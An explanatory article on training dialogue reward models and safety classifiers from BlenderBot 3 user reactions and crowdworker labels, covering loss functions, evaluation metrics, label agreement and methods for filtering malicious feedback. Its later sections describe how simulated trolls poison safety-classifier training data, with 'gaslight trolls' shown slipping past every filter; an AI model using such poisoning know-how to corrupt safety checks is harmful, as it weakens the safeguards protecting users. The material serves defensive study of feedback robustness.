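# Training reward models and safety classifiers for dialogue from user feedback and crowdworker labels

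## How human judgements of a conversation become a classifier

A public chatbot produces far more replies than its developers can check by hand, so they train classifiers to check them. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. One kind, the reward model, scores a reply by predicting how favourably people would judge it. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several candidate replies and to train the chatbot itself. Another kind, the safety classifier, predicts whether a message is safe, and is used mostly to block unsafe messages before anyone sees them.

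Reward models and safety classifiers both learn from human judgements, and it matters a good deal who makes them. Users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for free, while paid workers judge the same replies under instructions. Researchers at Meta had both kinds of label for the chatbot BlenderBot 3. In a follow-up study of its successor BlenderBot 3x, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained the same classifier on each kind of label and on mixtures of the two.

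### What goes in and what comes out

A training example consists of a message, the conversation that led up to it, and a label. The conversation is included because the same words can be harmless or offensive depending on what came before. For example, "Yes, they deserve it" is pleasant after a question about prize-winners but offensive after one about the victims of an attack. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, found that classifiers that made good use of the dialogue context detected offensive messages much better than classifiers without it.

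The label is a single bit: good or bad for a reward model, safe or unsafe for a safety classifier. The classifier turns the text into a number $z$, which can be anything from very negative to very positive, and the logistic function squeezes that number into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The developer sets a threshold, often 0.5, and classifies anything with a higher probability as good (or safe).

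### The BlenderBot 3 deployment

BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot built on a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. It could search the internet and store notes about a conversation. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the public website where Meta launched the chatbot in August 2022. Adults in the United States could use it, in English, after agreeing to terms that allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research. Users shared their conversations in de-identified form unless they unticked a box on the chat page.

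Each of the bot's messages had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon. Clicking thumbs-down opened a menu of five reasons: off topic or ignoring the user, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam or advertising, and "other". After the user picked one, the bot replied with a templated apology and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

The site also ran a safety classifier and a list of flagged keywords over both sides of the conversation. If either flagged a message, the bot changed the subject. Users therefore reacted only to replies that got past the filter, so their feedback covers fewer unsafe replies than it would have without the filter, and only ones the filter missed.

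Xu and colleagues later showed both the users' and the bot's messages from these conversations to crowdworkers who had passed an onboarding task. The workers marked each message good or bad and gave a reason if it was bad, much as the users had done. Three workers judged each message, and the majority decided the label.

The voting rule can change whether a reply is labelled bad. In an earlier and smaller check, Shuster and colleagues had counted a message as disliked if at least one of three workers disliked it. Suppose each worker has a 20% chance of marking a borderline reply bad, independently of the others. The reply is labelled bad about 10% of the time under majority voting, but about 49% of the time under the "at least one of three" rule. For the reward model's test set, Xu and colleagues kept only the messages on which all three workers agreed. This gives cleaner labels to test against,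 but it probably also makes the test easier than real traffic because it excludes replies that divide people.

### Four sources of labels

*Organic feedback* means reactions that users of a deployed chatbot give unprompted and unpaid. Xu and colleagues had 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from 5 August to 17 November 2022. Researchers don't pay for each label, but someone has to run a public service to collect them. According to Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, the advantage is that the data reflect what users want to talk about rather than what researchers thought to ask. The drawback is that the raters select themselves. Some are engaged, some barely pay attention and some want to teach the bot bad habits.

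*Denoised feedback* is organic feedback after an algorithm has removed labels that look careless or malicious. Ju and colleagues call users who label sincerely helpers and users who mislabel trolls. In the version that Xu and colleagues adopted, a classifier trained on part of the data predicts the labels in the rest, and the algorithm discards all feedback from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. This takes computing time and shrinks the dataset. It can also misclassify sincere users with unusual taste as trolls, which removes their judgements from the data.

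*Annotated labels* are judgements of individual messages by paid crowdworkers, who follow instructions and read other people's conversations. Xu and colleagues had 22,928 labelled messages with three workers judging each, which meant paying for nearly 69,000 judgements. Ju and colleagues mention the "significant monetary costs" of such work and add that the pool of suitable workers may be small.

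That opinion depends on the question and on who answers it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let their workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers judged a sample of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's online RLHF Book course lists the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface among the things a reward model compresses into a single number.

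*Existing safety datasets* are the fourth source, and they are free to download. Xu and colleagues added several because safety violations were much rarer in their own data than other faults. One came from Dinan and colleagues, who had asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages and told them to count as offensive anything that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. The labels are fairly clean, but they record what paid workers consider offensive in messages written for the task, and none of those messages came from BlenderBot 3 users' conversations.

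### Learning from one reply at a time

Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For single labelled messages the standard choice is binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the label is "good" and 0 if it is "bad", $p$ is the predicted probability of "good", and the logarithm is natural. For any given label, one of the two terms is zero.

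Suppose a user asks for a film like *Alien*, the bot suggests *The Thing*, and the reward model gives this reply a score of 1.39, so the predicted probability of a thumbs-up is $p = 0.80$. The loss is $-\log 0.80 = 0.22$ if the user presses thumbs-up and $-\log 0.20 = 1.61$, about seven times as much, if the user presses thumbs-down. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is $p - y$, which is $-0.20$ for a thumbs-up and $+0.80$ for a thumbs-down. Training moves the score against this slope, so a thumbs-up raises the score and a thumbs-down lowers it four times as strongly.

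This is a problem when labels are noisy. If the model had been 99% sure that the reply was good, a thumbs-down would have produced a loss of 4.61. The loss is the same whether the user spotted a real mistake or pressed the wrong button, so false labels have the largest effect on training when the reply is obviously good.

The same formula also determines what the output means. If ten people react to an identical reply and seven press thumbs-up, the average loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$. A well-trained reward model therefore estimates the share of its labellers who would approve of a reply, so the correct output depends on who the labellers are.

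The choice of which messages to label 0 also matters. Xu and colleagues trained on thumbs-up against thumbs-down and left out messages that received no reaction. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which documents how Meta improves the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes user-signal models, which are reward models that predict a particular user reaction, such as a thumbs up or a heart emoji. The label is 1 if that reaction occurs and 0 otherwise, so messages with no reaction are also labelled 0. Most users react to very little, so a model like this will presumably give low probabilities even to good replies, and the useful information is which of two replies gets the higher probability.

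### Learning from pairs

People can judge which of two replies is better instead of whether a single reply is good. In Bai and colleagues' study, crowdworkers chatted with an assistant that offered two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

The usual model for such choices is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each reply gets a score $r$, and the probability that people prefer reply $A$ to reply $B$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

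$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the chosen reply scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the model gives the worker's choice a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the worker had chosen the other reply, the loss would have been 1.70. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the gap is still 1.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this kind of training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

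The choice between the two losses depends mostly on how the labels were collected. Cross-entropy suits a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, while Bradley-Terry suits a choice between two replies. Cross-entropy is also preferable for safety because a filter has to accept or reject each message on its own. A Bradley-Terry model ranks two terrible replies just as it ranks two excellent ones, and its scores have no natural threshold below which a reply is unacceptable. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) similarly acknowledges that predicting each example separately would be better for questions with a right and a wrong answer, although its experiments used the pairwise loss throughout for uniformity.

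Current systems often use both crowdworker labels and user feedback. Nie and colleagues train Bradley-Terry models on their annotators' rankings and cross-entropy models on user signals. The main reward comes from the annotators' rankings because the user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

### Why 90% accuracy can mean nothing

A classifier's accuracy is the share of test messages it labels correctly, though this measure can be very misleading when one class is rare. Reward accuracy is the share of test replies that the classifier labels good or bad as the human annotators did, and safety accuracy is the share of test messages it correctly labels safe or unsafe.

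Ju and colleagues tested on 1,000 messages, 100 unsafe and 900 safe. A "classifier" that answers "safe" to everything gets 900 of them right. It scores 90% and catches nothing. Compare it with an imperfect but real detector that catches 80 of the 100 unsafe messages and wrongly flags 120 of the safe ones:

| | Always "safe" | Imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages caught, of 100 | 0 | 80 |
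| Safe messages wrongly flagged, of 900 | 0 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% |
| F1 for the unsafe class | 0% | 53% |

A classifier that gives everything the same answer is useless, yet here it has higher accuracy than the useful one. Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the share of correct answers within each of the two classes, which are 80% and 87% for the useful classifier. Any classifier that gives everything the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Ju and colleagues reported balanced accuracy.

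F1 combines two other quantities: precision, the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe (80 of 200 here), and recall, the share of unsafe messages that the classifier catches (80 of 100). With $TP$ for unsafe messages caught, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for unsafe messages missed,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{160}{160+120+20} = 0.53$$

Dinan and colleagues preferred the F1 of the offensive class because their data also had nine safe messages for every offensive one, and they wanted to find the offensive ones. But F1 depends on the proportion of unsafe messages, which makes scores from different test sets hard to compare. With the same error rates, the same detector's F1 rises to about 83% on a test set that is half unsafe and falls to about 11% on traffic in which 1% of the messages are unsafe, while its balanced accuracy stays at 83%.

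Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for balanced accuracy and give an example in which different measures rank two usable classifiers differently. Among 1,000 messages, 83 violated a policy. Classifier A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while classifier B missed 36 and raised 69. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy. They wanted to measure how often different language models misbehave, and A is better for that purpose. A is less clearly the better choice for filtering messages in a live chatbot. In this sample, balanced accuracy counts one missed violation as heavily as about eleven false alarms because safe messages are about eleven times as common, and a developer may not want that weighting. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because the better reply can appear in either position, so neither answer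 is rare.

Xu and colleagues measured the safety accuracies in the BlenderBot 3x study on the standard test set of Dinan and colleagues, which contains 2,700 safe messages and 300 offensive ones. If they scored the whole set as published, a classifier that always answers "safe" would get 90%, which is better than a figure in the eighties.

### Bad replies and unsafe replies

Reward models and safety classifiers share their inputs, their architecture and often their loss function, but their labels apply to very different sets of messages, so a model that is good at one task may not be good at the other. An unsafe reply is usually a bad one, although a user who asks for something dangerous may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that provides it. Most bad replies, however, are harmless, such as one that answers a question about weekend plans with the boiling point of water.

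Crowdworkers judged 16.9% of BlenderBot 3's messages bad but only 1.1% inappropriate. Roughly one bad reply in fifteen was a safety problem, and the others mostly ignored the user's last message or made no sense. A reward model can therefore do well by learning to spot these other failures. If it called every inappropriate reply good, it would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy on a random sample of the bot's messages.

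## How user reactions compare with crowdworker judgements

Users' reactions are much cheaper than crowdworkers' labels, but the two don't always agree. Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge thousands of BlenderBot 3 replies that users had already liked or disliked. The crowdworkers agreed with about 90% of the likes but only about half of the dislikes.

### How often users react

The data from August to November 2022 contain 227,637 conversations, with about 2.8 million messages from the bot. Although 31% of users gave feedback at some point, they liked only about 2.3% of the bot's messages and disliked about 2.2%, so more than 95% received no reaction. The most common complaints were that a reply made no sense (1.04% of messages) or was off topic (0.85%). Users flagged only 0.1% as inappropriate. Meta's figures from the first few days, published in an update to Shuster and colleagues'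 launch announcement, were similar: 1.36% nonsensical, 1% off topic and 0.11% inappropriate.

Users of some later products react even less often. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that developers using a coding assistant inside Google pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations, compared with 19% of conversations for BlenderBot 3. One possible reason is that a permanent banner told BlenderBot 3's visitors that their feedback could improve the bot, while Google's developers had work to finish.

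Even people who want to give feedback may not rate messages during a conversation. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) had 40 people chat with BlenderBot 3 for 10 to 20 minutes and then interviewed them. Most were willing to give feedback, but rating a message interrupted the conversation. One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it." The researchers suspect that people rate less when a conversation is more engaging, in which case the reactions would under-represent the best conversations. Their own small experiment doesn't clearly support this. The half of the participants who saw a version of the bot with a simple drawn face found the conversation more engaging and also reported more willingness to give feedback, though the difference in willingness could easily be due to chance.

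### How often crowdworkers agreed

The table compares each kind of reaction with the crowdworkers' majority vote:

| User's reaction | Replies with this reaction | Replies the crowdworkers judged | Share they called good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 51,338 | 2,965 | 89.7% |
| None | 2,637,942 | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Disliked, "other" | 5,195 | 1,390 | 70.5% |
| Disliked, nonsensical | 26,747 | 1,515 | 53.2% |
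| Disliked, inappropriate | 2,272 | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Disliked, off topic | 21,584 | 1,495 | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers preferred liked replies to ignored ones and ignored ones to disliked ones, so the reactions carry information. A like raises the chance that crowdworkers approve of a reply by only seven percentage points, because most replies were good anyway. An off-topic flag is much more informative, since crowdworkers called 62% of the replies with this flag bad, compared with 17.5% of the replies without a reaction.

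When each kind of dislike is weighted by how often users chose it, crowdworkers called about 49% of disliked replies good. Across likes and dislikes together, users and crowdworkers agreed about 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance predicts and 1 meaning complete agreement. For the BlenderBot 3 reactions, it is about 0.40.

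User feedback can match outside judgements much more closely than this. *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020) compared 4,729 yes-or-no satisfaction answers from users with trained annotators' labels, and found 97.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.79. The percentage is high largely because nearly everyone was satisfied. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 88% agreement. The system also could not ask users who interrupted it and told it to stop, and they were often dissatisfied. Still, a kappa of 0.79 is about twice the BlenderBot 3 figure. Outsiders can probably judge whether an agent did what the user wanted more easily than whether a chatty reply was good.

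The original BlenderBot 3 paper reported an earlier, smaller check in which crowdworkers agreed with 70% of likes and 79% of dislikes. Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from the voting rule, since the earlier check counted a reply as disliked if any one of three workers disliked it, while the later one required a majority. Suppose that each worker independently has a 41% chance of disliking a reply that a user disliked. At least one of the three will dislike it 79% of the time, but a majority will do so only 37% of the time. Requiring a majority raises agreement on likes, because two workers rather than one must dislike a reply to contradict the user. Real workers' judgements aren't independent, since some replies are obviously bad to everyone, which would explain why the later agreement on dislikes was 51% rather than 37%.

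The users had probably changed too. The paper came out with the launch, so its data presumably came from the small advertising campaign that Meta ran beforehand. Xu and colleagues saw far fewer adversarial conversations in that campaign than after the launch, and much less talk of divisive politics and of Meta itself. Within days of the launch, the bot's offensive replies caused a controversy (Fortune, 2022), and Xu and colleagues think press and social media coverage affected how people behaved towards it.

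### Why a user and a crowdworker might disagree

Developers worry most that users mislabel replies out of malice. A user who wants to corrupt the bot can like its offensive replies and dislike its polite ones. Careless users can produce similar labels. Ju and colleagues' simulations included users who flip most labels, users who label at random, and users who mark everything safe or everything unsafe. Their better filtering methods use all of a user's labels, because a single wrong label doesn't show which kind of user gave it, or whether a sincere person pressed the wrong button.

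A sincere and careful user can also disagree with a crowdworker, because the user knows things the crowdworker doesn't. Suppose someone asks for a good local restaurant and the bot recommends one that closed last year. The user presses thumbs-down and picks "nonsensical or incorrect". Three crowdworkers in other cities read a fluent, relevant answer and call it good. This may partly explain why crowdworkers approved of more than half of the replies flagged as nonsensical. Agreement was highest for off-topic replies, which are easier to recognise from the transcript alone.

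However, users can know what they wanted without knowing whether an answer is true. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. In such cases an expert annotator would be right to overrule the user, at least if the developer wants correct answers and not just satisfied users.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, measured the gap between participants and observers more directly. In 1,920 conversations, people role-played an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated the bot. Other crowdworkers read the same conversations and rated them on the same scales. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 for individual conversations, so a reader's rating was a poor guide to the participant's. For each chatbot's average ratings, the correlation was 0.97, so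 readers' average scores were fairly good at distinguishing better chatbots from worse ones. (The correlation between the rankings was lower, at 0.61, and with only four chatbots it could be chance.) A reward model learns from judgements of individual replies, so it doesn't benefit from averaging over a whole system.

The readers barely agreed with each other either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.05 and 0.11. Some of this disagreement came from carelessness. Svikhnushina and Pu rejected a quarter of the assignments because workers took a suspicious amount of time or contradicted themselves.

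Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from ambiguity. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the items. The average kappa was 0.33, a little below the 0.40 between BlenderBot 3's users and the crowdworker majority. The scales and conversations differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that users and crowdworkers may disagree about as much as crowdworkers do among themselves. Experts also disagree sometimes. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication specialists each made 1,050 judgements and mostly agreed, but the study treats their remaining disagreements as reasonable and concludes that even expert labels shouldn't count as ground truth.

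### What the majority vote is good for

Xu and colleagues' percentages therefore measure agreement with a particular group of readers under a particular voting rule. They are still useful because the crowdworkers followed the same instructions whether or not users had reacted to a reply, and had no motive to teach the bot to behave badly. If the share of replies they call good differs greatly between liked and disliked replies, the users' reactions must reflect something that other people can also see.

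Voting also removes some mistakes. If three workers each independently make a mistake on 10% of replies, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that all three share, such as not knowing that the restaurant has closed, and adding more workers from the same pool wouldn't help much with those.

This also affects evaluation, because a reward model that has correctly learned something from users will lose accuracy on a crowdworker test whenever the crowdworkers missed it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found a similar problem with language models as judges. They had a model revise its replies with and without access to user feedback. The revisions that used feedback fixed the targeted problem significantly more often, including on synthetic data where the researchers knew the right answer.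 Yet when a fix depended on the feedback, the judges often preferred the worse revision. Since the judges were language models, the result doesn't show that crowdworkers make the same mistake, but the restaurant example suggests that they could.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on how much the annotators agreed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a language model giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the human verdict on 93% of the unanimous items, but on only 80% of those where three or four of the five people agreed. High accuracy on Xu and colleagues' unanimous test set may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on replies that people find hard to judge.

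### Standard and adversarial conversations

If malice caused most of the disagreement, feedback should be much worse in conversations where users were trying to provoke the bot. Xu and colleagues had no record of users' intentions, so they used the safety classifier already running on the site. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise, which put 60,128 conversations (26%) in the adversarial group. On their project page, they describe the groups as about 70% and 30% of participants, but the split is by conversation, and the same person could have had both kinds.

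The split is crude, and Xu and colleagues call it "relatively arbitrary". The average conversation had about 23 messages, so it needed two flags to count as adversarial. In a conversation of 19 messages or fewer, one flag was enough, even if the classifier was wrong. A sincere discussion of racism or suicide could plausibly be classed as adversarial, while a troll who avoided obvious insults would be classed as standard.

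The classifier does separate conversations that differ in quality. Crowdworkers called 75.4% of users' messages good in standard conversations but only 45.5% in adversarial ones. The share of bot replies they called good fell less, from 85.5% to 77.2%. Inappropriate messages from users rose from 4.8% to 23.0%, which is expected because the classifier is designed to detect unsafe language. Users also ignored the bot's last message more often, which is stronger evidence because the classifier wasn't designed to detect that.

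Users who are hostile to a chatbot may still give honest feedback on its replies. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers rated 76.6% of the replies without a reaction as good. If users had pressed thumbs-down at random, about the same share of the disliked replies would have been good. Instead, crowdworkers rated as good only 35.6% of the replies flagged as off-topic, 48.2% of those flagged as nonsensical and 50.0% of those flagged as inappropriate. They agreed with off-topic and nonsensical flags slightly more often than in standard conversations.

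Likes look less reliable in adversarial conversations, where crowdworkers rated 80.9% of liked replies good, compared with 91.7% in standard conversations. Part of this drop reflects the bot's worse replies, but the gap between the share of liked replies rated good and the share for replies without a reaction also shrank, from 6.9 percentage points to 4.3.

Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds of 1% and 2%, which helps to show which of these findings depend on the cutoff. Each pair in the table gives the share of replies that crowdworkers called good in standard and then in adversarial conversations:

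| Threshold | Adversarial share of conversations | Liked | No reaction | Flagged off topic | Flagged inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 93.4% / 86.0% | 87.4% / 78.4% | 42.2% / 35.0% | 46.1% / 45.6% |
| 2% | 42% | 93.1% / 84.2% | 86.9% / 77.6% | 40.1% / 35.5% | 44.5% / 46.8% |
| 5% | 26% | 91.7% / 80.9% | 84.8% / 76.6% | 38.8% / 35.6% | 44.0% / 50.0% |

The general pattern holds at every threshold: disliked replies in adversarial conversations are much worse than those without a reaction, and liked ones are somewhat better. Xu and colleagues also reported a smaller finding, that crowdworkers were less likely to confirm an "inappropriate" flag from an adversarial conversation, but that six-point gap shrinks at the 2% threshold and disappears at 1%.

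In adversarial conversations, the advantage of liked replies over those without a reaction falls from 7.6 points at the 1% threshold to 4.3 at 5%, as one would expect if the most heavily flagged conversations contained the most insincere likes. However, the trend could be noise. Crowdworkers probably judged only about 550 liked replies from adversarial conversations at the 5% threshold, so the figure for liked replies alone has a margin of error of roughly three points.

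Another problem with the lower thresholds is that they partly sort conversations by length. At 1%, one flag is enough to label any conversation shorter than 100 messages adversarial, and longer conversations have more chances to be flagged. The adversarial conversations at this threshold average 31 messages, while the standard ones average fewer than 16.

Adversarial conversations contain 29% of the bot's messages but only about 20% of the reactions, because their users press both buttons less often. Even if all of that feedback were worthless, it would be a minority of the organic data. On this evidence, malice explains only a small part of the disagreement between users and crowdworkers, since even in standard conversations crowdworkers gave good ratings to more than half of the replies that users had flagged as nonsensical.

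### How few safety failures there are

At the rates the crowdworkers found, a developer who labels a random sample of 10,000 bot messages should expect about 1,690 bad replies, including about 110 inappropriate ones. With three workers per message, that takes 30,000 judgements, or more than 270 for each inappropriate reply. If the developer sets aside 8% of the messages for testing, as Xu and colleagues did with their annotations, the test set will contain about nine inappropriate replies. Each one a classifier misses would lower its measured detection rate by about 11 percentage points.

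In adversarial conversations, 2.4% of the bot's messages were inappropriate, compared with 0.59% in standard ones. Sampling 10,000 messages only from adversarial conversations would therefore yield about 240 inappropriate examples instead of 110. However, these would disproportionately be replies to people goading the bot, so a classifier trained on them might learn less about failures in ordinary conversation.

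Users' flags are another way to find safety failures, but they miss most of them. Users flagged 0.1% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, so even if every flag had been correct, the flags would have caught only about one in eleven of the messages that crowdworkers considered inappropriate. The shortfall is worse in adversarial conversations, where inappropriate replies were four times as common as in standard conversations but users flagged messages at almost the same rate (0.104% against 0.099%). Presumably, some of these users were trying to get offensive replies and so had no reason to flag them.

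The flags are still useful for finding bad replies. Crowdworkers judged all 2,272 replies that users had flagged as inappropriate and called about 1,230 of them (54%) bad, compared with 17% of the bot's messages in general. They did not necessarily call the flagged replies bad for being inappropriate.

Users' messages contain many more safety violations than the bot's. Crowdworkers judged 7,172 user messages and found 10.3% inappropriate, or about 740. A bot sample of the same size would contain about 80 inappropriate messages. If a safety classifier is trained on both, most of its examples of inappropriate messages will therefore come from users.

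## Filtering out careless and malicious users

Ju and colleagues check users' labels against each other. If most labels are right, a classifier trained on some of them can predict what the rest should be. A label that contradicts the prediction is suspicious, and so is a user who gives many such labels. Paying people to check users' reactions instead would give up most of the cost advantage of organic feedback.

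### Predicting each label from the others

The algorithm splits the training examples into $k$ groups of similar size, called folds. It trains a classifier on $k-1$ of them, uses it to predict the labels in the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold. Every example then has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on that example. A classifier trained on a false label can memorise it and predict the same label, which would hide the error.

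The algorithm compares each prediction with the user's label and removes or changes the labels that look wrong. It then trains a new classifier on the cleaned data and uses that classifier to clean the validation set (the examples used to decide when training stops) in the same way. The final classifier learns from the cleaned versions of both sets.

There are several ways to act on a disagreement. Suppose a user has labelled these five messages:

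| Message | User's label | Predicted probability of "safe" | Probability of the user's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People like you are vermin" | Safe | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Thanks, that helped a lot" | Unsafe | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "Nobody would miss you" | Safe | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "What a lovely dog!" | Unsafe | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "It's so brave of you to wear that" | Safe | 0.70 | 0.70 |

*Per-example flipping* reverses the first four labels and keeps the fifth. It changes every label that differs from the prediction, so the cleaned labels are the classifiers' predictions. Users' original labels affect the cleaned labels only by training the classifiers.

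*Per-example removal* deletes the first four examples. It loses some data, but it doesn't assume that the prediction is right whenever the two disagree.

*Soft bootstrapping*, which Scott Reed and colleagues proposed in 2014, needs no folds. It keeps every example but mixes the label with the classifier's own current prediction during training:

$$L = -\sum_k \big[\beta t_k + (1-\beta) q_k\big]\log q_k$$

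Here $t_k$ is 1 for the class the user chose and 0 for the other, $q_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\beta$ is the weight on the user's label. With $\beta = 1$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\beta = 0.8$, the target probability of "safe" for "Thanks, that helped a lot" is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.18$ instead of 0, so the false label has a weaker effect.

### Judging the user as well as the label

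The per-example methods keep the fifth label because "It's so brave of you to wear that" could be a compliment. But it could also be mockery, and a user who marked "People like you are vermin" as safe is not a good judge of the difference.

*Per-user removal* takes this into account. It calculates the share of a user's labels that contradict the predictions and, if the share exceeds a threshold $\theta$, discards all of that user's labels. Here the share is four out of five, so with $\theta = 50\%$ it discards all five.

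The *combined method* removes users above the threshold and then removes any remaining label that contradicts its prediction. The threshold can be more lenient than in plain per-user removal, because the second step removes bad labels from users who mislabel only some of the time.

*Soft per-user removal* gives each label a score that depends partly on the label itself and partly on the user's other labels:

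$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(U(x)\setminus x), \qquad f(x) = yp + (1-y)(1-p)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the user marked the message safe and 0 if unsafe, and $p$ is the predicted probability of "safe". So $f$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the user's label, as in the last column of the table. $U(x)\setminus x$ is the set of the same user's other examples, and $g$ is the average of $f$ over them. The algorithm removes examples that score below a threshold.

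The user's first four labels have an average $f$ of 0.15. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the fifth label scores $0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.425$. If the threshold is 0.5, the algorithm drops this label even though its $f$ of 0.70 suggests it is probably right. The same label from a user whose other labels average 0.85 would score 0.775 and stay. Even a label that looks wrong, with an $f$ of only 0.20, would score 0.525 and stay if it came from that second user, whereas per-example removal would delete it.

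Setting $\alpha = 1$ ignores the user's other labels, and setting $\alpha = 0$ ignores the label itself. (Ju and colleagues write at one point that $\alpha = 0$ gives the per-example method, but according to their formula it is $\alpha = 1$.)

Per-user removal is reliable only if each user has given enough labels. Suppose the classifier is right about 70% of messages, trolls mislabel 80% of theirs, helpers mislabel none, and all these errors are independent. With a 50% threshold and two labels per user, per-user removal would catch only 38% of the trolls and wrongly remove 9% of the helpers. With ten labels each, it would catch about 68% of the trolls and remove 5% of the helpers. With 50 labels each, it would catch about 95% of the trolls and remove hardly any helpers.

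BlenderBot 3 conversations that received any reactions averaged between two and three reactions each. Some people had several conversations, but many users probably gave too few labels for this kind of judgement to work well.

### Results on simulated trolls

Nobody knows exactly which labels in real feedback are false, so Ju and colleagues built a benchmark, SafetyMix, in which they do know. They took the crowdworker safety data of Dinan and colleagues, treated its labels as correct, and added false ones. They then assigned the messages to simulated users, half helpers and half trolls, with about ten messages each. They used only 200 messages for training and 24 for validation because more data would have made the task too easy.

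There are six kinds of troll. Standard trolls write ordinary messages and flip 80% of the labels. Master trolls also flip 80%, but they write messages that are harder to classify, such as insults without swear words. Lazy trolls choose a label at random 80% of the time, so about 40% of their labels are wrong. Safe trolls mark everything safe, and unsafe trolls mark everything unsafe. Gaslight trolls write only subtly unsafe messages and mark them all safe.

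The table gives the final classifier's error (100% minus balanced accuracy) on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. For the last column, Ju and colleagues removed all the troll data and nothing else, which is possible only in a simulation.

| Users other than helpers | Untreated | Flipping | Per-example removal | Soft bootstrapping | Per-user removal | Combined | Soft per-user removal | Perfect removal |
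|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard trolls | 31% | 23% | 19% | 24% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 20% | 18% | 28% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 18% | 20% | 16% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 17% | 21% | 19% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 11% | 8% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
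| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 29% | 31% | 21% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Standard trolls make 40% of all labels wrong, which raises the error from 4% to 31% if nobody filters the data. Per-example removal lowers the error to 19%, and the combined method lowers it to 12%. Even perfect removal leaves an error of 8%, because it reduces the amount of training data. The combined method thus eliminates 19 of the 23 percentage points that filtering could eliminate.

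In Ju and colleagues' experiments, a user's whole record was most useful when combined with a check of each label. Removing users alone did worse than removing individual examples against standard, master and lazy trolls. Discarding a user also discards the labels that a part-time troll got right. These results support a slightly narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that methods which consider the user's whole record work best.

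The figures are averages over ten runs, or five for the two soft methods, and have no margins of error. Differences of one or two points may well be noise.

### Why gaslight trolls get through

No method did better than untreated training against gaslight trolls, and all except soft bootstrapping did worse. In this simulation the helpers write only ordinary messages, so every subtly unsafe message in the training data comes from a troll and has the label "safe". The classifiers learn to label such messages safe, so their predictions match the trolls' labels.

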